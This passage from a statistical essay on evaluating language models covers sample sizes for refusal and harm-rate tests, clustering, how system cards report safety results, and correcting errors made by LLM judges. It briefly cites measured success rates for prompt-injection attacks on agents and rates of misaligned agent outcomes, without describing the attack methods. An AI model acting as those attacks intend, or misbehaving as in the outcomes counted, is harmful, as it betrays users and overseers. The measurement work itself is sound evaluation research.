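252 prompts are enough with four samples per prompt from each model. Repeated sampling helps more here than when estimating a single rate, because pairing removes much of the variance between prompts. If a prompt costs as much as four responses, the cheapest design takes three samples per prompt from each model.

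Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if there is no sampling noise and the two models' scores are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5. He uses 1/9 for the variance ω², but those assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to 727. The same error affects his calculation that, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the correct variance and the sampling noise he assumes there, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

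When each model gives one yes-or-no response per prompt, only discordant prompts, on which the two models behave differently, help show which has the higher rate. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the variance of the difference in rates simply as the share of discordant prompts divided by the number of prompts. In the example, about 20% of prompts are discordant. If only 5% were, the same 628 prompts could detect a difference of 2.5 points.

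Small tests of refusals can easily have too few discordant pairs. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, increased its refusal test from 30 to 50 pairs after a power calculation. Even with 50 pairs, if nine are discordant, the test has 80% power only when the true split between the two directions is at least 91 to 9. To detect a split of 75 to 25, about 30 of the 50 pairs would have to be discordant.

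A power calculation can also mislead if it counts pairs of results rather than tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding models, ran a pilot and calculated how many pairs of results it needed. The final study had 13 repetitions of each of 36 tasks, or 468 pairs per model, but the design effect for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 468 pairs are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. As the paper acknowledges, the study's power depends on the 36 tasks, and no calculation had determined that number. One model's results differed by 27.6 points between wordings, but this was inconclusive because the smallest effect the study could reliably detect for that model was 34.9 points.

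### Planning from earlier results

All of these formulas need variances that the tester doesn't know before the test. Qiu checked whether a pilot can supply them, using 15 GSM-Symbolic source questions to predict how much more scores on other questions vary when 100 problems come from ten templates instead of 100. The median prediction over 20 ways of splitting the data was close, as described earlier, but individual predictions were off by between −13% and +16%. With only six source questions in the pilot, the errors ranged from −38% to +20%.

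The finite-population correction, which that prediction needed, multiplies the variance between templates by 1 − t/T when a test uses t of the T templates in a pool. Drawing 30 of 40 templates therefore leaves a quarter of that variance. Omitting the correction produced errors of 13% to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25% to 35% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks. The correction is right only for claims about the pool itself. It doesn't apply when a tester wants to generalize to wordings that nobody has written yet, even if the test used every template in the pool.

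Concentrating the test on a few templates also made the ordinary intervals unreliable. These intervals are about 13.5 points wide however many templates there are. The table shows how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the true score.

| Templates × problems | Ordinary interval | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

The cluster bootstrap does much worse on SWE-bench, where the clusters are code repositories. Its coverage was 53% with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, and zero with 40 tasks from one repository, because every resample is then identical. Qiu instead takes ρ from the pilot and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √[1 + (m−1)ρ], where m is the number of problems per template or repository. This raised coverage to 93–98% on these concentrated designs.

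Qiu also shows how to choose a design in advance. Suppose a team can use 100 problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Based on the pilot, the predicted standard deviation is 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with ten, so only the designs with 50 or 100 templates meet the target. If the team has only 20 templates, writing more problems for each won't help much, because going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

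The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the 100-problem test itself, so it is worthwhile only if the team reuses the estimate of ρ. Earlier results can replace the pilot. On SWE-bench, public results for ten systems predicted the typical change in spread for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the design included at least two repositories. Results for only three systems predicted it nearly as well.

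These are capability data, and the math results come from one small model. Qiu warns that ρ is specific to each pair of model and benchmark, and I expect it to transfer even less well for refusals. In *DeflectBench*, GPT-5.5 refused about half of the prompts while DeepSeek and Grok refused almost none, so a pilot on either would have been nearly useless for planning a test of GPT-5.5. Results from a previous version of the same model are probably a better guide.

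### Planning for rare harms

When the expected rate is close to zero, testers usually want to know how many prompts they need for a result with no failures to be informative. Kaur works this out for existing safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful response to 520 independent prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%.

That bound is useful for common harms but not for rare ones. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Kaur calls this false certification. Keeping the chance of this below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight audited benchmarks contains. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 prompts.

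Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder still. To have 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs 4,670 prompts for each model with a two-sided test. (This assumes separate sets of prompts, so pairing could reduce the number.)

The required test size also depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, and that releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should want to see no harmful responses on 9,204 prompts before approving the release. Seeing none on 520 prompts barely changes the odds, because the worse model would pass that test 77% as often as the better model.

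Clustering raises all these numbers. With families of 25 paraphrases and a correlation of 0.1 within them, the design effect is 3.4, which would raise the required number of prompts from 2,995 to about 10,200. But Kaur notes that the design effect is only an approximation here and recommends a beta-binomial model. Under that model, with the same correlation, the tester would need 243 families, or about 6,100 prompts. If all paraphrases in a family behaved identically, the tester would need 2,995 families.

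Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for new prompts here too. Suppose the harm rate averages 1 in 1,000 and follows a beta distribution across prompts with ρ = 0.5. A tester who sends 520 prompts six times each has a 28% chance of seeing no harm. If she sends 3,120 different prompts once each, for the same number of responses, the chance falls to 4%.

### What system cards report

A reader can do these calculations for a published test only if the developer reports the number of prompts, the number of samples per prompt and the unit of the rate. In Kaur's example of Claude 2, described earlier, four failures in 328 prompts give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per response can't be calculated exactly, because the card reports only that about half of the responses were affected in one of the four cases. The observed rate could be anywhere from about 0.3%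 to 1.1%.

The share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response also rises with the number of samples per prompt. A prompt with a 10% chance of a harmful response on each sample has a 41% chance of producing at least one in five samples and an 88% chance in 20. Developers who use different numbers of samples per prompt therefore can't compare these rates.

Reporting hasn't improved much since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. It gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% ± 0.73 points for single harmful requests without a system prompt, but doesn't give the number of prompts or samples or explain what the margin represents. The margin for the earlier Claude Opus 5 is 0.16 points. If Anthropic calculated both margins the same way, the smaller one would require about 15 times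 as many independent responses, allowing for the slightly different rates.

Some margins look like normal-approximation intervals. For example, the harmless rate on child safety is 99.90% ± 0.15 points, which extends past 100%. Results of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin, and readers can't calculate an upper bound for them without the number of prompts. Anthropic gives more detail about a test of influence operations, which uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If ρ within scenarios is 0.5, those 160 conversations provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

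OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts but doesn't name the method. It reports most behavior rates without the number of prompts. For example, in a test of workplace tasks, it gives no counts for Astra's 0.0% rates on four of seven kinds of misaligned outcome when the model has no policy on when to ask for confirmation. The card does warn that observing no attacks in another test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

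On 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%. That figure alone is consistent with an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 0.6%, if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, to 8.5%, if attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest. But OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which makes the result easier to interpret because it shows how quickly the risk grows with repetition.

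Kaur examined nine public disclosures from leading developers and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the outcomes were correlated. The developers already have these numbers, so publishing them would take almost no effort.

### From pilot to final design

A tester can put the pieces together as follows:

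1. Define the rate, including which requests and wordings it covers, and choose the margin of error or the smallest difference that would change a decision.
2. Decide which prompts count as independent. Estimate how many separate requests or paraphrase families are available, and what each would cost compared with a response.
3. Look for earlier results from a similar model on similar prompts. If there are none, run a pilot with at least 15 independent groups, and preferably 30, taking two or three samples of each prompt.
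4. Estimate the behavior rate, ρ and the two variances. For a comparison, run both models and estimate the variance of their paired differences. If templates and requests are crossed, use a decision study instead of the simple formula.
5. Calculate m, then the number of prompts. Repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values of ρ. If the behavior is rare, work out how many prompts a clean result would need.
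6. If the test is too expensive, accept a wider margin or make a narrower claim before seeing the final results.
7. Freeze the prompts, keep those from the pilot out of the final set, and run the test at its planned size. Stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant would produce too many false positives.
8. Report the numbers of groups, prompts and samples, together with ρ and the type of interval.

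Suppose the pilot finds a compliance rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5, but ρ could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.7. With two samples per prompt, the tester needs between 160 and 209 independent prompts for a margin of 5 points, depending on ρ, so she should prepare 209. If the rate turns out to be 30% and ρ is 0.5, her margin with 209 prompts will be 5.4 points.

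## Correcting the rate for judge errors

Increasing the sample size doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose a tester sends 2,000 unrelated prompts once each, and the judge flags 10% of the responses as compliant. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it catches 90% of the compliant responses, and a specificity of 0.95, so it wrongly flags 5% of the refusals. With ten times as many prompts, the judge would still wrongly flag 5% of the refusals.

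### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The judge flags a response either because the model complied and the judge noticed, or because the model refused and the judge made a mistake. If μ is the true compliance rate, f the share of responses flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

f = μ × Se + (1−μ) × (1−Sp)

Solving for μ gives

μ = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

For the tester's data, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5.9%, which is about 118 compliant responses in a sample of 2,000. The judge flags 106 of them, along with 94 of the 1,882 refusals.

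Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

If the judge flags only 4% of responses, the formula gives (0.04 − 0.05)/0.85, or −1.2%. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of responses even if the model never complies, so 4% is lower than false alarms alone would produce. Either the judge happened to make fewer mistakes than usual, or its specificity on these responses is higher than 0.95. The tester should report a rate of zero with an upper bound, and check the specificity.

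Rare behaviors are the hard case because false alarms swamp the real events. The table uses the same judge.

| True rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

A model that complies 0.1% of the time gets flagged almost as often as one that complies 1% of the time. Small errors in the specificity also change the corrected rate a lot. If the judge flags 10% of responses, raising its specificity from 0.95 to 0.96 raises the corrected rate from 5.9% to 7.0%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, with the specificity still at 0.95, raises the corrected rate only to 6.7%.

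In practice the tester has to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labeled. If people label h₁ compliant responses and h₀ refusals, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1−f)/n + (1−μ)² × Sp(1−Sp)/h₀ + μ² × Se(1−Se)/h₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of responses that only the judge labels. Suppose people label another 200 random responses, of which about 12 are compliant and 188 are refusals. If the tester treated the judge's error rates as exact, her 95% interval would be 4.3% to 7.4%. Allowing for their uncertainty widens it to 1.9% to 9.8%, and about three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity. Even with an unlimited number of judged responses, the margin of error would be 3.6 points. In the case where the judge flagged 4%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 2.7%.

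(The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which helps when there are few labels.)

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, skips the sensitivity and specificity. The tester takes the judge's rate on the large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on a random, human-labeled subset:

estimate = judge's rate − average of (judge's label − human label)

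Labels are 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. In the same case, 94.1% of responses are refusals, and the judge wrongly labels 5% of them as compliant, which adds 4.7 points to its compliance rate. It also misses 10% of the 5.9% of responses that are compliant, which subtracts 0.6 points. Its labels are therefore too high by 4.1 points on average, and subtracting that from its reported rate of 10% again gives 5.9%.

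The two methods agree exactly here because I used the true error rates. A real subset would differ a little by chance. Suppose people find 10 compliant responses among the 200, and the judge flags nine of those and nine of the 190 refusals. The human rate in the subset is 5%, and the judge's rate is 9%, compared with 10% in the large sample. The judge's higher rate in the large sample suggests that the subset contains slightly too few compliant responses, so we might raise the human rate:

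estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the subset)

The methods differ only in λ. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Expected margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 5.0% | ±3.3 points |
| PPI++ | 0.45 | 5.4% | ±2.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 6.0% | ±3.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.17 | 6.2% | ±4.0 points |

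Rogan-Gladen and plain PPI are both less precise here than using the 200 human labels alone, even though the judge is fairly good. Lee and colleagues derived when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and judging is free, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the correction to help. In large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as human labels alone.

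### Which correction to use

In a paper first posted in November 2025, Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the labeled responses come from another source. Suppose the tester reuses labels from an older model that complied 30% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. On the old responses, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel, so the judge's average error is 0.5 percentage points. PPI would therefore give the new model a compliance rate of 9.5%. PPI++ would give about 14%, and Rogan-Gladen would still give the correct 5.9%.

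In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, assuming that the labeled responses are a random sample of those being tested. They proved that Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance than PPI whenever the judge is imperfect, and that PPI++ has the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no labels in large samples. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the data labeled, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen's intervals always contained the true win rate, but they covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

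These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues study the case where the labels come from a different population, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. The important practical question is whether a judge makes the same mistakes on different models.

In May 2026, Fiedler tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two judges and two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from a knowledge test. He measures a judge's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

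Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than the other model's. With one set of labels shared between the models, Rogan-Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true difference.

The large error comes from the λ in Rogan-Gladen, which is 1/J. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the judge's assumed false alarm rate changes the corrected rate by roughly ten points. Fiedler shows that PPI++ has to use the same λ if it borrows labels from another model, which makes it equivalent to Rogan-Gladen and just as sensitive to that error.

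He recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with intervals. These checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On math questions, for example, the difference in J wasn't significant, but Rogan-Gladen with shared labels put Gemma a statistically significant 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

I think the tester should label responses from every model she tests and use PPI++. She needs some new labels anyway to check whether old ones still apply, and she can use the new labels directly for PPI++. Sharing labels makes more sense for a long series of tests in which earlier checks have shown that the judge treats the models alike.

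### Bounding the judge's error rates

When there are few labels, another option is to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues proposed this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026). They calculate 75% intervals for the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate from the human labels. They then find the behavior rate and error rates that make all the labels most probable, keeping the error rates within those intervals. With the 200 labels above, the sensitivity would have to be between about 71% and 94%, and the false alarm rate between about 3.5% and 7%.

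The bounds reduce variance but can introduce bias if they exclude the true error rates. Shen and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, an error in the false alarm rate causes much more bias than an equal error in the sensitivity. In a test on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, their method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A tester could get the same improvement by labeling about 10% more responses. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence did better, reducing the mean squared error by over 30% when labels were scarce.

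The method uses the same human labels to set the bounds and to estimate the rate, which the paper's theory doesn't cover. I would use the method to improve a point estimate, but I wouldn't rely on it for a safety claim that needs a guaranteed interval.

### When the judge's errors differ between templates

In a test with many prompts, the judge may also be less accurate on some templates than on others. Suppose a model complies with 6% of requests in both a direct template and a role-play template, and the judge catches 90% of compliant responses in each. The judge's specificity is 0.98 for direct requests but 0.92 for role-play, where it sometimes mistakes a harmless story for compliance. The tester estimates an average specificity of 0.95 and applies it to both templates.

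| Template | True rate | Share flagged | Corrected with one specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Role-play | 6% | 12.9% | 9.3% |

The correction increases the false difference from 5.6 to 6.6 points because it divides by J. The average of the two corrected rates is still 6%. If the labeled responses have the same mix of templates as the test, a single correction can therefore give the right overall rate even when it gives the wrong rate for every template.

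Real judges can disagree much more than this about particular kinds of prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight types of attack. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate under keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest under a language-model judge (2.7%).

A judge's error rates can also depend on which models it is judging. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare Claude Opus 4 with three opponents, the judge's estimated specificity ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 across opponents. Each estimate came from fewer than 50 labeled comparisons, so some of that variation is due to chance.

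### Choosing which responses people label

The solution is to stratify the human labels, which means sampling them separately from groups in which the judge might behave differently:

1. Divide the responses by tested model and by whatever is likely to affect the judge, such as framing or language. With 50 templates, group similar ones so that each group gets enough labels.
2. Within each group, separate the responses that the judge flagged from those it didn't, and have people label a random sample of each.
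3. Multiply the share flagged by the share of flagged responses that people confirm. Add the share not flagged times the share of those that people find compliant.
4. Average the groups, weighting each by its share of the population that the behavior rate describes.

In the example with 2,000 responses, the judge flagged 200. If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, they should find, on average, about 53 compliant responses among the flagged ones and about 0.65 among the unflagged ones. The estimate is then 10% × 0.53 + 90% × 0.0065, or 5.9%. Its margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for PPI++ with labels on 200 randomly chosen responses, because more of the labels go to flagged responses, where the judge is often wrong.

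The tester has to keep the weights because people checked half of the flagged responses but only one in 18 of the others. If she calculated the sensitivity directly from the 200 pooled labels, she would get about 99% instead of 90%.

She should also have people check some of the unflagged responses. If they label 100 and find no compliance, the rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which would add 2.7 points to the overall rate. To show that the judge misses compliance in fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged responses, she would need about 3,000 labels with no misses. For very rare behaviors, human labeling can easily become the most expensive part of the test.

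All of these methods treat the human label as correct. When people disagree about what counts as compliance, the tester needs a rule for settling disputes before she can measure the judge's errors.

### Resampling prompts and labels together

So far each response has come from a different prompt. If the tester samples each prompt several times, the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, so the human labels are clustered by prompt too.

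In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) estimated how often Japan's prime minister was on screen in television news, using the output of a face recognition system and a subset of human labels. Frames from the same broadcast resemble each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.71. Standard PPI++ intervals, which ignore this, contained the true share only 25% to 54% of the time instead of 95%. With a formula that treats each broadcast as a cluster, coverage was 93% to 95% in all settings except one with few labeled broadcasts, where it was 88%.

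For a test with many prompts, the cluster bootstrap can also estimate the uncertainty of the corrected rate. The tester resamples prompts, keeping each prompt's judge and human labels together, and recalculates the judge's error rates or λ in every resample before correcting the rate.

To compare two models, the tester keeps both models' responses to a prompt together when resampling. If the human labels come from a separate set of prompts, she resamples that set separately. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when human labelers have found very few compliant responses. If they label 200 responses to unrelated prompts and find only three compliant ones, about 5% of resamples will contain none, and the tester can't calculate the judge's sensitivity in those resamples.

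The tester should also spread the labels over many prompts. When Broska and Howes labeled 5% of the frames, the typical error was nearly twice as large when they labeled whole broadcasts as when they spread the labels over all broadcasts.

If the tester uses the judge's verdicts to choose which responses to label, as in the stratified design, their formula doesn't apply and she needs the bootstrap. Using earlier human labels to choose them is a further problem because most work that applies PPI to AI evaluation assumes independent sampling or a sampling plan fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

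### Asking the judge ten times

Having the judge label each response several times and taking the majority vote can be a cheaper alternative to human labels, but only if the judge's mistakes are independent across repeated labels of the same response.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) reports an experiment in which seven open models each judged ten times whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On 150 items, half of them correct, the intraclass correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the majority vote of ten judgments was no more accurate than a single judgment.

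The correlation also undermines methods for estimating a judge's error rates without human labels. A latent class model treats the true label as unknown and infers the error rates from how often repeated judgments disagree. If the model assumes that those judgments are independent, it counts consistent mistakes as correct answers. Zhang and Martinez found that such a model's 95% intervals for the false alarm rate missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings they tested.

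Using a beta-binomial model to allow for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced items. But the intervals for the false alarm rate averaged 53 percentage points wide, so they were not very informative. The method also needs a judge that flags true cases more often than false ones, and nobody can verify that without human labels.

In three settings with weak judges, labeling only five to seven items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 28.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose items whose share of correct answers matched the true share, which a tester wouldn't know.

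### The AI Security Institute's judge model

PPI corrects a rate but doesn't show where the judge goes wrong. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian regression for this at the UK AI Security Institute. For ratings from 1 to 10, it explains each score as

average + grader + AI model + item + (grader × item)

where the graders include both people and automated judges. The grader term shows whether a judge is stricter than people are, and the last term shows whether it is stricter on particular items. Adding a grader × AI model term tests whether a judge favors its own model family. For yes-or-no labels, the same terms can go into a logistic model, and a tester with many prompts could add a grader × template term. With many graders, the regression can use partial pooling, separately for people and for automated judges. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges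 on trial* gives a plain-language summary.

The regression can also explain why graders disagree. In one example, most of the disagreement came from automated judges consistently giving lower scores than people did. A standard measure of agreement was below zero, which made the judges look useless, but it rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's average shift. A tester can correct a consistent shift much more easily than random mistakes.

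All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to use the method rather than how real judges behave. The regression above has no term for the individual response. It estimates the average difference between the judge's scores and people's, and doesn't directly give the judge's sensitivity and specificity. I would use it to decide which groups of prompts need separate human labels, then correct the rate within those groups.

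### When to report the uncorrected rate

The tester can't correct the rate reliably if she has labels only for another model's responses, if the judge's J could be close to zero, or if she has too few labels to estimate the specificity. She should then report the share of responses that the judge flagged, and describe it that way. Next to it she should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and say how many labels these estimates come from and which model's responses were labeled.

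A researcher who doesn't know the judge's exact error rates can still show how much they might matter. If the judge flags 10% of responses, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97, the true rate could be between 3.6% and 8.0%, before allowing for sampling error. Reporting that range is more useful than reporting a single corrected rate based on a guessed specificity.

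Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the judge looks unreliable. This applies to uncorrected rates too, which can't support a ranking of models when the judge is as unreliable as Mistral Large was in the biology test. Its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, but Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead.
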